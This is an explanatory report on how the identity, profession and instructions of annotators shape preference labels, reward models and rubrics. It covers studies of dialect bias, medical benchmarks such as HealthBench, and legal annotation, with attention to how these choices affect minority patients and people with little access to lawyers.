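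They also compared the scores of matching texts in the two varieties. On the translated texts, all 17 models favoured mainstream English. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American English and two showed no significant preference. Speakers of the dialect rated one translation tool's output only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, so awkward wording may partly explain the low scores for translated texts.

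Even when the prompt was in African American English, the reward models favoured replies in mainstream English. Some users may want that, as Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect found a chatbot that used it less trustworthy than one that used standard English. The fall in accuracy is a clearer problem, because the reward model more often picks the worse answer.

Mire and colleagues suggest that the fall may partly come from the scarcity of African American English in preference datasets. If so, the datasets would need more text in the dialect, and recruiting more Black annotators to compare answers in mainstream English might not help much.

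Newer reward models show a less consistent pattern. Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave ten of them reasoning problems in both mainstream English and African American English, each time with the same correct answer. Eight models scored that answer significantly differently depending on the dialect of the question, but the differences were small. On average, scores were higher for mainstream English in algorithm problems and for African American English in logic and planning problems.

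These gaps are a sign that dialect affects the score. But they are gaps between different prompts, and training compares answers to the same prompt, so they would not necessarily change what a language model learns.

Elle trained no models, so the experiment cannot identify the cause. But some of the unequal treatment begins before annotators are involved. Nine language models that had only been pretrained all predicted African American English less well than mainstream English.

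In an earlier paper, *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), Elle had seven older reward models score the possible answers to survey questions, then compared the scores with the answers of 60 American demographic groups. How closely a model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. But when the groups were ranked by how closely a model matched them, the order tended to be similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 (1 means identical rankings). The models matched Southerners with less formal education best.

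Different reward models could agree like this because their annotators shared certain views, because their base models did, or because of how the test works. In the last case, for example, a model that scored all the options about equally would match whichever groups were most evenly divided. One experiment gives some reason to suspect the base models. Christian and colleagues trained reward models on two preference datasets with no comparisons in common, and the gap between the models built on Llama and those built on Gemma was similar with either dataset.

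*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) also found significant differences between groups' average scores in every reward model tested. The best-performing models tended to have smaller gaps. One of the two fairest was ArmoRM, Wang and colleagues' model with the visible gate. Better reward models may reduce some disparities even if the annotator pool stays the same, although comparing finished models cannot establish that.

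### When the source of a bias is known

Researchers can trace a model's behaviour to its annotators with certainty by simulating the annotators. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) signed each answer in a preference dataset with a first name that suggests a gender and a race. They then simulated 60 annotators who, on average, favoured certain kinds of name by about one point on the Bradley-Terry scale.

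Before training, the model used the favoured and unfavoured names equally often. After ordinary DPO, it used the favoured kind with a probability of 0.96, which corresponds to a β of about 3.2 in the earlier formula. Ali and colleagues' real participants had no such shared preference, which may be one reason their models differed so little.

Ferrara and colleagues' method gives each annotator a separate number for bias towards a chosen feature, so that training can discount that bias. The method removed 81% to 95% of the shift. The developer has to name the feature first, which is easy for a signature but harder for caution, because caution can make a medical answer better.

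People can also influence a model through what they write. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested versions of a model, each trained on Reddit posts by one group, such as Germans or conservatives. On 193 questions from the World Values Survey, these versions came closer to the groups' real answers than a model that was only told to answer as a group member. But neither approach reproduced how people's answers to different questions are related, such as whether those who value family highly also tend to respect authority.

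None of these training experiments used different pools of annotators for different domains. Ali and colleagues' participants all rated answers about gender, and Ferrara and colleagues' artificial annotators applied the same biases to every kind of prompt. There is now some evidence that a group's ratings can change a model within one domain, but it is still untested whether separate pools for medicine, law and creative writing give a single model different priorities in each, beyond the differences the tasks call for.

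A theorem by Ferrara and colleagues shows that ordinary labels cannot separate an answer's real value from a bias that all annotators share. If every annotator favours cautious answers by one point, the votes look the same whether caution is really worth one point or is worth nothing and every annotator has a one-point bias towards it. When annotators judge some of the same comparisons, the votes reveal how their biases differ from one another, but this isn't possible when medicine and law use separate pools of annotators.

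## In medicine, whose priorities do the labels carry, and what does this mean for minority patients?

HealthBench, the test that OpenAI built from doctors' rubrics, records its annotators' priorities as written criteria worth between −10 and 10 points each. *Does the Citation Matter?* quotes one criterion that awards 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and another that deducts 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one.

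The test's seven themes show what its designers wanted from a health assistant. Three deal specifically with caution and directness: sending people to emergency care when they need it, hedging when the evidence is uncertain, and asking for missing context. The other four are giving enough detail, matching the user's expertise, adapting to local conditions, and handling tasks such as medical notes.

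The criteria reward completeness more than anything else. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo et al., 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations for Japan. Of its criteria, 43% concern completeness, 29% accuracy, 16% awareness of context and only 7% the quality of communication. Google's AI search summaries, which are short at an average of 283 words, earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy but only 21.6% of those for completeness. A short answer may be what a tired or less confident reader needs, but it will usually score badly.

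### From one criterion to a score

HealthBench scores an answer by adding up the points for every criterion the answer meets, including negative points, and dividing by the total positive points available. In a rubric with 60 positive points, meeting a nine-point criterion adds 0.15 to the score.

One of the 79 consultations, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, is about sudden chest pain. One criterion in its rubric awards nine points for giving Brazilian emergency numbers. Hisada and colleagues first translated the conversation and rubric into Japanese without adapting them, then collected three answers from each of 18 models. None of the 54 answers earned the nine points. After the researchers changed the criterion to require 119, Japan's ambulance number, 48 of the same answers earned them. The other six advised calling an ambulance or going to an emergency department but left out the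 number.

An answer from Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119 and not to drive. The same answer scored 0.51 under the translated rubric and 0.84 under the adapted one. The translated rubric also penalised it for not telling the user to take aspirin. If a developer used the translated rubric as a reward, training would favour answers that give Japanese patients a Brazilian phone number.

### What 60,896 grades show about doctors' disagreement

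In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 grades from 186 of HealthBench's doctors. Each grade records whether a doctor thought an answer met a criterion. A case is one answer paired with one criterion, and 94% of cases had exactly two graders.

The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They disagreed most about whether an answer sought enough context (30.0%), followed by emergency referrals (25.8%), and least about hedging (19.2%). The researchers then estimated how much of the variation in the grades came from each possible source.

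| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| The doctor (how readily each one marks criteria as met) | 2.4% |
| The criterion (how often answers meet it) | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

A doctor's background could matter even though differences between doctors account for only 2.4% of the variation in grades. Each grade is yes or no, so most of the variation will always come from individual cases. If the average doctor marks 76% of criteria as met, a 2.4% share means that about a third of doctors will mark fewer than 69% or more than 82%. Suppose half the doctors came from countries where the typical rate is 71% and half from countries where it is 81%. That ten-point gap would account for only 1.4% of the variation, so the 2.4% could easily include it.

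Researchers outside OpenAI cannot check for such a gap because the published grades identify doctors only by anonymous codes. Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess even the doctors' specialties from the cases each doctor graded. They found no sign that doctors disagreed more or less when grading within their own specialty, but they acknowledge that their guesses were too rough to rule out a difference.

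The analysis also cannot detect a value that all the doctors hold. If all 186 believed that an assistant should recommend a clinic visit at the slightest doubt, that belief would not increase the share of variation attributed to the doctors, even if patients found the advice excessive.

The remaining 81.8% includes both random inconsistency and differences that depend on the case, such as when a doctor is lenient in general but strict about chest pain in women. Borgohain and Mariathas could not separate the two, because no doctor graded the same case twice.

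They did find one such pattern, in how individual doctors apply particular criteria. When they accounted for it, the criterion's share of the variation fell by half. This suggests that about 8% of the variation comes from doctors' individual readings of criteria, roughly three times as much as from their general leniency. If Nigerian and American doctors differed over when to refer a patient, the difference would probably be part of that 8%.

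Missing information had a clearer effect. For 711 of the conversations, doctors had separately recorded whether anything was uncertain and whether more information could resolve it. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked key facts or was unclear, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain, so the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high. When the uncertainty was in medicine itself, they disagreed on 13.4% of cases, almost the same as when nothing was uncertain.

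Doctors may fill such gaps with assumptions from their own practice. One who works near a large hospital may assume that a patient can get a scan the same day, while a rural doctor may not. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the uncertainty categories account for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. But if the explanation is right, a doctor's background matters most when a patient leaves out a lot of information. Patients who write in a second language or don't know which symptoms matter probably leave out more.

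Doctors elsewhere also agree more on facts than on judgments of degree. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had ten German doctors grade AI answers to exam-style questions. The doctors' agreement on whether an answer was correct had an average kappa of 0.612, even though they could see a reference answer. Their agreement on how difficult each question was had an alpha of only 0.208. The gap is large, although the two coefficients are not strictly comparable.

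### Criteria from China and Japan

Rubrics from other countries give some idea of how much HealthBench depends on who wrote it. For *ClinConsensus*, the Chinese dataset, Zheng and colleagues gave doctors a list of 73 general criteria to draw on. These criteria balance caution and directness in much the same way as HealthBench. Under them, an assistant should begin with the warning signs when an emergency is possible, recommend medical care only when there is a reason to, and not offer "please consult a physician" in place of a real answer.

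The clearest differences concern the health system. Under the list, assistants should follow Chinese guidelines first, then East Asian ones, then European and American ones. They should also direct patients to the right level of hospital, explain what insurance might cover and avoid drugs that China's regulator has not approved. Some of these rules come from Chinese law, so the list doesn't reflect only the preferences of Chinese doctors.

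The scoring rules also set priorities. HealthBench can give an emergency warning several times as many points as a minor detail. *ClinConsensus* counts all 30 criteria in a case equally and gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than ten. Missing a warning sign therefore counts the same as missing a tip about diet, a limitation that Zheng and colleagues acknowledge.

These rubrics seem to describe an ideal answer, more thorough than what doctors ordinarily write. Doctors who answered a sample of the *ClinConsensus* cases met only 34% of the criteria when other doctors scored them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 met 52.1% across the full dataset, graded by an AI that was stricter than the doctors who scored the sample. A model trained on these criteria could learn to give much longer answers than a doctor would, whether or not patients want them.

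Japanese researchers have checked how well HealthBench's criteria fit Japan's health system. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025) found that almost 17% of HealthBench's conversations and 60% of its criteria needed adapting for Japan or could not apply there. In their later study, Hisada and colleagues graded the same answers under the translated and adapted rubrics. The verdict changed for 17.7% of the criteria they had modified, and for 25.5% of those they had adapted specifically to Japanese care. Regrading unchanged criteria altered only 7.3% of verdicts, so inconsistent grading explains only part of the difference, and much of it comes from the changes to the criteria.

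Nearly all of this is invisible in the average scores, which rose by only 0.027, and the ranking of the models stayed much the same. A developer who checked only the averages would have concluded that translation was good enough.

The adaptation is also rare evidence on whether Japanese doctors have different priorities or just work with different facts. The doctors could change the points for any criterion, but did so for only 14 of about 1,000. Mostly they corrected phone numbers, drugs, guidelines and the names of services. This suggests that they accepted most of the original weights. But the drafts they reviewed already had HealthBench's points, and busy reviewers often leave a number alone unless it looks plainly wrong. Doctors assigning points from scratch might have chosen differently.

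Doctors in one pool can also contradict each other. In one HealthBench rubric, Hisada and colleagues found a criterion that awarded 7 points for advising someone to stop a medicine and another that deducted 10 for the same advice. They attribute such contradictions to several doctors writing criteria without reconciling them.

### Doctors, patients and health-equity specialists

Within a profession, raters' preferences can vary widely with seniority. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), eye doctors compared answers from AMIE, a medical AI system from Google, with answers by the doctors who had written the cases, without knowing which was which. Consultants, the most senior group, preferred AMIE's answer in 36% of comparisons, fellows in 55% and residents in 67%.

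On the Bradley-Terry scale, a reward model trained on the consultants' choices would score AMIE's answers 0.58 points below the human ones, while one trained on the residents' choices would score them 0.71 points above. The percentages are shares of comparisons, not of doctors, so a few doctors with strong preferences could account for part of the gap. Still, a developer that describes its annotators only as "eye doctors" leaves out whether they are consultants or residents, a difference that could reverse the result.

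Annotators' professional focus matters too. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024), Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues asked doctors, health-equity specialists and members of the public to look for bias in answers from Med-PaLM 2, an older Google medical model. Health-equity specialists study unfair and avoidable differences in health between groups. The raters looked for problems such as stereotypes, information that was wrong for some groups, and failure to challenge a prejudiced question.

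| Questions | Doctors reporting bias | Health-equity specialists reporting bias |
|---|---|---|
| 240 mixed questions, 100 of them written to provoke bias | 7.8% | 22.0% |
| Seven datasets designed to expose bias | 14.1% | 12.6% |

The specialists reported bias almost three times as often as doctors on the mixed questions, but about as often on the seven datasets. A developer therefore can't correct for the difference between the two professions with a fixed adjustment.

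Members of the public rated only the mixed questions. By majority vote within each group, the public reported bias more often than doctors or specialists did. Younger people reported it more than older people, and Black participants more than White participants. Men and women did not differ significantly. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the public may have noticed things the professionals missed, or reported bias to be safe when they lacked the expertise to judge.

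The gap was wider when raters compared two answers, as they do in preference data. For ordinary health questions, doctors found one model's answer less biased than another's in only 4% of pairs, while health-equity specialists did so in 21%. A reward model can't learn to avoid bias from a pair that the annotator considers equally biased, so the specialists would have given it about five times as many pairs to learn from.

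Recruiting specialists would not have been enough to catch every error. Med-PaLM 2 repeated a false belief about differences in skin thickness between Black and White patients. Only one of five doctors and one of five specialists flagged the answer, so a majority vote in either group would have accepted it.

Studies that ask patients and doctors to judge the same answers are rare, and one of them found little difference. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), patient actors and specialist doctors compared the AI system AMIE with primary care doctors. Both groups leaned towards AMIE, which typically won 42% of comparisons to the doctors' 8%, with no clear preference in about half. But patient actors don't have to live with the illness or pay for the treatment, so their preferences may differ from those of real patients.

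*Between Knowledge and Care* (2026) suggests why real patients might judge differently. People with type 2 diabetes compared AI's information with having none, while doctors compared it with the standard of good clinical care, so an incomplete answer can satisfy patients but not doctors. The two groups saw different answers, so we can't tell from the study how often this would change a rating. Both groups agreed that AI should explain but not take over treatment. One doctor was happy for patients to bring AI printouts to an appointment but didn't want AI to tell them to adjust their insulin.

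Patients' standards also vary with the task. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a panel of patients read replies to messages from people with cancer. They trusted the chatbot's explanations about as much as the doctors', but rated 49% of its replies about medical decisions as slightly trustworthy or worse, compared with 7% of the doctors'. The same kind of annotator judged both tasks, so a change in annotators is unlikely to explain the difference.

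There is less evidence about nurses. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study in which nurses were more likely than clinicians or medical assistants to recommend a tool that drafts replies to patients. But the nurses were judging a tool they used at work and may have liked it because it saved them time.

### How patients' own reports changed the reading of knee X-rays

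The clearest case in which new labels changed the results for Black patients dates from 2021 and concerns knee osteoarthritis, not language models. Doctors grade the severity of the disease from X-rays, using a scale from the 1950s. The scale was developed from a population that was not very diverse, according to Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021). Among patients with the same grade, those on low incomes and those from minority groups report more pain. They are less likely to qualify for a knee replacement and more likely to receive opioids, which are riskier.

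Some doctors suspected that the extra pain came from outside the knee, for example from stress. To find out, researchers from Stanford, Harvard, Chicago and Berkeley trained a neural network to predict each patient's reported pain from the X-ray alone. According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, they trained it on 2,877 people and tested it on another 1,295. They then measured how much more pain Black patients reported than others after accounting for disease severity.

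The radiologists' grades accounted for only 9% of the racial gap in pain, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. Much of the "unexplained" pain therefore seems to have had a cause in the knee that the standard grade missed. The results were similar for patients with lower incomes and less education.

The makeup of the training data also mattered. The researchers trained one version of the model without any Black patients, and five others after removing the same number of randomly chosen non-Black patients instead. All five predicted pain better and reduced the gap more than the version without Black patients. The datasets were the same size, so a shortage of data cannot explain the result.

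The study replaced radiologists' grades of visible damage with patients' reports of pain, which changed both who supplied the labels and what they measured. It therefore can't show that Black radiologists would have graded the X-rays differently. It still used expert judgment, since the network also learned to predict 19 features that radiologists look for.

Patients know best how much pain they are in, but doctors are better judges of whether two drugs interact. For language models, the closest equivalent to asking patients about their pain would be to ask them whether they understood an answer, could afford to follow it and felt taken seriously. Doctors would judge whether the answer was safe.

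A poor choice of label can also create a disparity. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes research in which an algorithm for allocating health resources put Black patients at a disadvantage because it used health costs as a measure. Costs reflect the care people received, which can be much less than they needed.

### Which harms to minority patients come from the labels?

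Medical models are less accurate for some patients than for others. *FairMedQA* (2025) tested 12 language models on 4,806 pairs of medical questions that differed in details such as the patient's race or sex. Accuracy differed between groups by 3 to 19 percentage points.

Some other figures are harder to interpret. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study in which adding a patient's demographic details changed 20.3% of answers across six models. But it warns that researchers rarely check how many answers change when they ask the same question again. If repeating the question changed 15% of answers, the demographic details would account for only about five points of the 20.3.

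Patients can also get worse answers without mentioning their race or income. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) retold clinical cases as patients might describe them, and models became less accurate. It also cites evidence that typing errors and colourful language change a model's advice about how urgently someone needs care. People who write in a second language, or who have little experience of talking to doctors, may be more affected.

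*MIRA* (2026) describes a failure that users would find especially hard to notice. When a question suggests that the user knows little about medicine, a model may reply in simple, fluent language but leave out facts the person needs to decide what to do. An annotator who sees only the simplified answer could easily reward its clarity without noticing what is missing.

None of these tests varied who labelled the training data, so none can show that annotators caused the harm. Some of the harm almost certainly begins earlier, in pretraining. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) compared models pretrained on different collections of text and found that those trained on a large healthcare collection overprescribed opioids for American Indian and Middle Eastern patients and underprescribed them for older people. Models trained on general web text showed a different pattern. Changing the doctors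 who compare a model's answers would not remove these associations from the pretraining text, although the doctors' choices might teach the model not to act on them.

*Same Illness, Different Voice* also cites a finding that medically tuned models are not reliably less biased than general ones. Medical training, whether from textbooks or doctors' ratings, therefore does not guarantee fairer answers.

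Labels can do harm more directly when the people who write a rubric don't anticipate a patient's situation. The correct Japanese ambulance number earned no points because the doctors who wrote the criterion had Brazil in mind. The same could happen within one country. Suppose an uninsured woman asks about her four-day headache, and the rubric gives seven points for advising her to see a doctor but none for telling her where she can get free care. An answer that names a free clinic scores no higher than one that sends her to a doctor she can't afford. If developers train a model on that rubric, the training won't favor the more useful answer.

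Better criteria could reduce this problem. Under the Chinese list, assistants should favour advice that users can follow given their income and distance from a hospital, and should not blame a woman's chest pain on anxiety without considering her heart. HealthBench's emphasis on seeking context should also help, because a model that asks about insurance can adjust its advice. But the doctors disagreed more about context-seeking than about anything else, so their labels give a weaker signal on the skill that patients in unusual circumstances need most.

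The tests that developers now use to compare their strongest models may also draw attention away from patients. *InclusionMed* examined 388 medical tests, kept four public ones and added one of its own. All five mainly concern the work of health professionals or administrators. *InclusionMed* left out HealthBench, which has many questions from patients, because it no longer distinguished between the models well enough. Its successor, HealthBench Professional, does, but its questions come from doctors.

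## In law, whose priorities do the labels carry, and what does this mean for people with little access to lawyers?

Competent lawyers may give different answers to the tenant who wants to stop paying rent until his landlord repairs the heating. They may disagree about the rule itself if courts have read the local statute in different ways, or about how it applies, for example whether a cold flat in April counts as unfit to live in. They may agree that he can withhold rent but disagree about the risk, because a tenant who gets the procedure wrong can lose his home. They may also disagree about whether he needs an explanation of the law, a letter to send or the number of a free advice service. If an annotator records only which answer she preferred, nobody can tell which of these disagreements lay behind her choice.

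Judges who have the same facts, statutes and precedents can still disagree about the rule. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on 110 US Supreme Court cases in which the majority and the dissenters gave opposite answers to one yes-or-no question. When the models saw only the facts and the question, they gave the majority's answer 91% of the time, perhaps because they remembered the decisions. When they also received a summary of the dissenting judge's legal philosophy, without the judge's name, they gave the dissenter's answer 41% of the time instead of 9%. So the models can reason from more than one view of the law, but they have a strong default. That default is harmless where the majority's view has become the law. On questions that no court has settled, it could reflect the views of whoever labelled the training data,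 though the experiment did not test this.

### How often lawyers disagree

Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026), in *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, studied disagreement about whether a court has applied a law. Two legally trained annotators read 1,015 passages from French court decisions and judged whether each one applied a particular article of the Civil Code without naming it. For instance, a court might apply the presumption of good faith just by writing that growing rent arrears do not prove bad faith.

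The two annotators agreed on 66.6% of passages, which gives a kappa of 0.33. One said "yes" to 50% of passages and the other to 67%. A third annotator settled the 339 disputes, mostly in favour of the stricter annotator, and the final share of "yes" labels was 44%. A developer who had hired only the more generous annotator would have had about 50% more "yes" labels, from someone with similar training reading the same texts.

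Many of the disputes were about how to separate facts from law. By the third annotator's count, 43% of the disputes involved passages that only described facts or repeated a party's claims.

The one-third disagreement rate can't be generalized to all legal judgments, because the researchers had kept only passages that an AI model had marked as applying the article, which filled the sample with borderline cases. On 100 passages that the model had rejected, the same two annotators agreed on 98.

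Floro and colleagues also found that two-thirds of their best system's false positives fell on the disputed passages. Disputed passages made up only a third of the total, but they were 56% of the passages where the final answer was "no", the only ones where a false positive can occur. The false positives were therefore only moderately concentrated where lawyers disagreed.

An older study found even weaker agreement. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, asked two specialists to read the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and highlight the passages that led them to expect a violation, or no violation, of a given article. Their word-by-word agreement averaged a kappa of 0.24. This is a demanding test, since two lawyers can highlight different sentences and still expect the same outcome.

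The main cause of disagreement was missing context. The specialists wanted to know whether an allegation was primary or secondary, and which part of a long article it concerned. Better information would probably have removed some of the disagreement, so not all of it reflects a difference in values.

More experienced reviewers don't necessarily agree more with one another. In *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers*, Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2024) had three groups check ten procurement contracts against a list of standards. Senior lawyers were the least consistent with one another, scoring 0.72 on Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that does not correct for chance. Junior lawyers scored 0.77 and outsourced reviewers scored a perfect 1. The gap between senior and junior lawyers is small, and the outsourced reviewers' score may only mean that they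 applied the checklist mechanically. The researchers, who work for the legal software company Onit, still used the senior lawyers' majority view as the correct answer, so the least consistent group set the standard for the others.

There is very little published evidence on annotator demographics in law, and none of these studies shows whether a lawyer's gender, ethnicity or class affects the labels. Xu and colleagues list personal bias and differences in training as possible causes of disagreement, but they had only two annotators, far too few to test either.

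### The same lawyers, two kinds of label

In JudgmentBench, Yang and colleagues tested whether the form of the label matters when the pool of annotators stays the same. For each of 30 commercial tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three intended levels of quality: excellent, good and intermediate. The 51 lawyers scored answers against an expert's rubric for some tasks and compared answers in pairs for others. The table shows how well each method recovered the intended order.

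| Measure | Pairwise choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order (1 is perfect) | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Comparisons won by the intended better answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

In the first two rows, a single lawyer picks the better answer only two times in three, but the ranking is near-perfect because it pools many lawyers' judgments. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of quality levels on each task. If each one independently has a 67% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 93% of the time.

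Pooling annotators' judgments cannot help in the same way if a rubric rewards the wrong things. Yang and colleagues found that two answers of different quality earned the same points on a single criterion about three-quarters of the time. Extra annotators would only make the rubric scores more precise. The lawyers may also find it easier to compare two answers than to score one, or may recognise qualities, such as persuasive force, that are hard to write down in advance. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and better rubrics might have produced better results.

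The "intended order" also reflects the judgment of a lawyer with more than 30 years of experience in commercial transactions, who reviewed different ways of varying quality and judged this one realistic. The criteria for an excellent answer were depth, precision, completeness, explicit reasoning, nuance and a willingness to take positions, but not plain language or practical next steps. The pairwise choices therefore recovered one commercial conception of quality, which a tenant may not share.

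Length accounts for much of the result. The answer intended to be better was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons. Twelve of the lawyers later judged 300 pairs in which the researchers had regenerated the weaker answer to be longer than the excellent one. The excellent answers' win rate in these comparisons fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If the change only reversed the effect of length, an excellent answer would win about 57% of the time against a weaker one of equal length. That assumption is doubtful, because a longer answer can also contain more useful analysis.

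*It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024) found a similar taste in other lawyers and in law students, who generally preferred a wordy document to a brief one, possibly because they associate length with precision. But when they believed that AI had written the wordy document and a person had written the brief one, they rated the brief one higher. Annotators' beliefs about who wrote an answer can therefore affect their labels too.

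A reward model trained on choices like these could learn to score longer legal answers higher. Long answers may suit a company's legal department, but a tenant with a hearing tomorrow may not read far enough to find the part they need.

### Asking about the facts or about the rule

The question annotators are asked can change the labels even more directly. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, invented four sets of rules, including a dress code and a policy on dogs in apartment buildings. They showed one group of online workers the rule and asked whether a photograph or comment broke it. They asked a second group only whether the photograph or comment had the features that the rule prohibited, such as a large dog, and counted any "yes" as a violation. For each set of rules, each group judged 2,000 items, with 20 judgments per item.

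The factual questions produced more violations in all four settings, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The gap was between 15 and 20 percentage points for pets and school meals, and under 8 points for clothing and online comments. A gap remained when the researchers explained the setting to the people answering the factual questions. Models trained on the factual labels also found more violations than people who were asked about the rule directly.

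Gaps of this size can reverse a majority vote. Suppose a lease bans large dogs, and 60% of annotators say that a tenant's dog is large but only 45% say that it breaks the rule. A majority vote on the dog's size would label the case a violation, while a vote on whether the tenant broke the rule would not. A landlord's screening tool trained on the factual labels would therefore flag more tenants for breaking their leases.

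The experiment tested members of the public on invented rules, so the gap might be smaller among lawyers, who learn to separate facts from rules. It can still complicate comparisons between legal datasets. If one group of annotators described facts and another judged violations, their labels could differ even if the groups were otherwise alike.

### What lawyers and their readers look for

Few studies compare what lawyers and laypeople want from a legal answer. For *Objection Overruled!* (2024), Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues collected answers to 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law from ChatGPT and three British lawyers. They then asked UK residents to rate, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on each answer.

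When participants did not know who had written the answers, they gave ChatGPT's an average score of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. A second experiment with 78 new participants found a smaller gap in the same direction, 7.08 to 6.82. Among people who knew the source, the scores did not differ significantly.

One question came from a tenant whose landlord had allowed a dog and was now threatening eviction under a "no pets" clause. The lawyer's answer is mostly about whether a spoken agreement can change a written lease, and cites a Supreme Court ruling, but contains no advice on what to do. ChatGPT's answer is vaguer about the law but suggests negotiating and contacting the housing charity Shelter. Someone facing eviction might find ChatGPT's answer more useful.

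Another example shows the danger of relying on lay readers. A man said his father had received a ticket under the "Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT repeated the name and described an offence of obstructing the road. The lawyer presumed the ticket was issued under a different law, the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, and explained the offence under that Act. A reader without legal training would struggle to see that the two answers concern different offences, let alone tell which is right.

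The experiments measured laypeople's willingness to act, but no lawyers rated the same answers, so the results don't show how much lawyers and laypeople would disagree as annotators. Three lawyers are also a small sample for judging how lawyers write.

There is some evidence that legal professionals and users disagree about whether AI should give tailored legal advice. Schneiders and colleagues describe workshops in which Cheong and colleagues asked legal professionals how AI should handle legal questions. The resulting guidelines recommended that models state facts about the law and refrain from advising on a person's own case. *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025), however, found that people who brought legal problems to GPT-4 tried to get answers that fitted their circumstances. It also warned that skimming the model's answers could give them a false sense of competence.

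These preferences would lead to different labels for answers to the tenant with no heating. A lawyer following the workshop guidelines would favour an answer that explains the general rule on withholding rent, while the tenant would probably favour one that tells him what to do this month. The lawyer's caution is reasonable, because an assistant that lacks one fact about the lease could give ruinous advice. But general information is much less useful to someone who cannot pay a lawyer to apply it.

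### Tenants, migrants and defendants

*Logical Lease Litigation* (2025) cites an estimate that as many as 90% of US tenants facing eviction go to court without a lawyer. For them, advice to consult a lawyer may be no more practical than advice to visit a clinic is for an uninsured patient.

JudgmentBench has no tasks from criminal, family or immigration law, and all its tasks and annotators are American, so we can only infer what lawyers in large commercial practices might overlook. A company's lawyer may want every exception in a memo, while a tenant needs the court deadline and the right form at the top. A migrant may need a warning that an application could alert the authorities to her status. A defendant may first need to be told not to describe the events to a chatbot. A commercial lawyer could know all of this and still not think to reward it when comparing two drafts of a closing checklist.

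Commercial lawyers' labels may not disadvantage people with little access to lawyers. A third of JudgmentBench's lawyers practise labour and employment law, and lawyers at large firms often take on poor clients for free. No one has shown that training on commercial lawyers' labels makes a model's answers to tenants worse. It might even improve them, if the lawyers' care with documents and deadlines carries over.

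*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly how models handle vulnerable clients. Twenty-five legal experts wrote two accounts of each of 461 Chinese and American court cases, one of what the client believed and one of what the court found. An AI system then played the client as cooperative, dependent, withdrawn or adversarial. The model being tested could ask questions for up to ten turns before writing a legal memo, which other models graded using the experts' criteria.

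The 26 models tested did worse with dependent clients, who defer to the lawyer and don't know which facts matter, and with withdrawn clients, who volunteer little. Clients who argued back reduced performance much less. Real people may hold back out of fear or shame, particularly if they have suffered abuse, so a model that does well with confident clients may fail those who most need help. These styles were simulated, though, and real clients often change their manner during a conversation.

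The models also tended to accept the client's version of the law. In one dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 collected 95% of the relevant facts but interpreted only 10% of them correctly. It followed the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages, without first establishing whether the contract or company policy promised the bonus.

Ordinary preference labels are poorly suited to correcting this, because an annotator who reads only the client's message can't penalise an answer for missing a fact that the client left out. The *DLawBench* experts could do so because they had read the court's decision, and their criteria gave credit for asking the right questions. Their choice of cases is still limiting, because the American ones all come from federal courts, while state and local courts hear most evictions.

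### Do legal answers depend on who is asking?

Models can also treat people differently because of how they write. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) cites an experiment in which models saw a criminal defendant's tweets and recommended harsher sentences if the tweets were in African American English.

In their own experiment, the researchers took real conversations from the PRISM dataset and added the same legal question to the end of each, such as whether an employee can refuse to let an employer track her phone. Two open models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, had to answer yes or no. The researchers then tested whether the answers were more favourable to some groups of users than to others.

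Llama 3 was more likely to give women and non-binary people a legally favourable answer than men. Qwen3 showed no such gender pattern, but it gave favourable answers more often to Black users than to White users, and less often to users of mixed ethnicity. On questions about government benefits, both models were less likely to answer that women and non-binary people qualified, although gender had no bearing on eligibility.

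The average effects on the legal answers were small. If a model was evenly split on a question, they would change its probability of a favourable answer by at most two or three percentage points. The researchers chose legal questions on which the models were especially uncertain, so the effects on ordinary questions may be even smaller. They also did not check whether participants had stated their identity outright, so the models may have been responding to more than style.

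A favourable answer can harm the person who receives it if it is wrong. For example, a model that wrongly tells a tenant he may withhold rent increases his risk of eviction. The study measured whether answers were consistent between groups, not whether they were correct, so it can't show which groups received worse legal information.

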